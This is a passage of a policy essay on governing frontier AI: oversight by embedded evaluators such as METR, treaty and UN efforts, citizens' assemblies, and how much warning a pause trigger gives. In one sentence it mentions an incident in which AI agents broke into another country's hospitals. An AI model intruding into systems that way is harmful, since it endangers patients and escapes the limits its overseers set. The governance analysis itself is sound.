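Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would depend on the company's consent. Karpf reports that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would probably apply for one eventually. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic.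 He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed.

METR's record only partly supports this criticism. In May, METR told Anthropic that a risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic later decided which of METR's evidence the public could see, and METR couldn't overrule that decision.

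Two of the other executives' ideas have related problems. Hassabis would model his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, and thinks AI companies would probably have to fund it. Musk would give competitors a week or two to look for faults in a new model. He reasons that they understand the technology and have an incentive to keep one another honest, but they would also have an incentive to delay a rival's launch.

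Karpf's objection to industry-led pacing is partly an argument for binding law, because he wants governments to enforce the rules. But law can also entrench the leading companies. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep selling their existing models, while a newcomer could not legally train one as large. The draft also gives two governments vetoes over decisions that affect everyone else.

Nadella wants "broad representation across the ecosystem, countries, and fields". Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further by proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Governments would still need to inspect data centers and punish violations. The assembly might be most useful for deciding when to relax a limit. The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition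 for lifting its proposed ban, and an assembly that had heard the evidence could be a better guide to that support than an opinion poll.

### Whether the law can keep up

*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how long the UN has taken to build its present role. Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, all 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the General Assembly created its scientific panel and dialogue in August 2025, but none of these steps limits anyone's AI.

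Governments have agreed on one binding treaty about AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty's exemptions, which cover most private-sector activity, to limit its effect. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so a pacing treaty with the same exemption would leave out most of the development it was meant to pace. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) accepts that international governance of AI may be desirable but finds it less clear that international law should provide it.

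To save time, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a broad convention of the kind Villalobos and Maas prefer, with a separate protocol on global safety and security. States could probably agree on the convention quickly because it would commit them to little. But the limits would be in the protocols, and negotiating those would be slow.

Lawyers may not have to wait for states to agree on a new treaty. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that AI executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Harold Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process because the groups developing rules for cyberspace "were all stalemated". According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group has produced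 a series of statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, for example against health care and elections. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI as well.

A similar statement could help with incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Experts could set out within months what a government owes another country if AI agents from one of its companies break into that country's hospitals. They couldn't limit training or give inspectors the right to enter a data center, because those need consent from states.

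*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* argues that people who think AI treaties are impossible tend to focus too much on the United States. It points out that the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed AI laws in the past three years. National laws are faster to pass than treaties, and governments need them anyway to carry out what they promise abroad, but they don't solve the problem of a rival country that refuses to pass its own.

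### The case against waiting for a trigger

Other critics think conditional treaties would require too little, a complaint that applies to much of what the companies and their staff have said. *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework* describes the employees' statement as asking for the ability to slow AI if future systems begin to outstrip safety measures. OpenAI's Chris Lehane promised in September to support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Both proposals postpone the decision to slow down, and the companies can keep building until it is made.

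Opponents of a treaty see uncertainty as a reason to wait, while Yudkowsky and Soares, in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, see it as a reason to act early. The draft doesn't show that the danger is close, and the need to act now is one of the two claims that Barrett and colleagues consider less well supported.

Political opportunities can also pass. In September, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that experts feared the window for American AI regulation was closing fast before the midterm elections. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by the time they were held.

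Whether waiting is reckless depends on how much warning the trigger gives and how quickly governments can respond. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be any length from zero to 24 months. If governments need a year to locate chips, train inspectors and order a pause, they would be too late half the time. If they have done most of this beforehand and need only two months, they would be too late about 8% of the time.

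That is a reason to start the inspections and chip registers now, even for people who would delay the pause itself. But governments have the least reason to pay for preparations while the trigger looks remote. A treaty could require these preparations from the first day, as the 2025 version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty partly does. People who want a halt now would still object to the remaining 8%, since they expect a failure to be irreversible.
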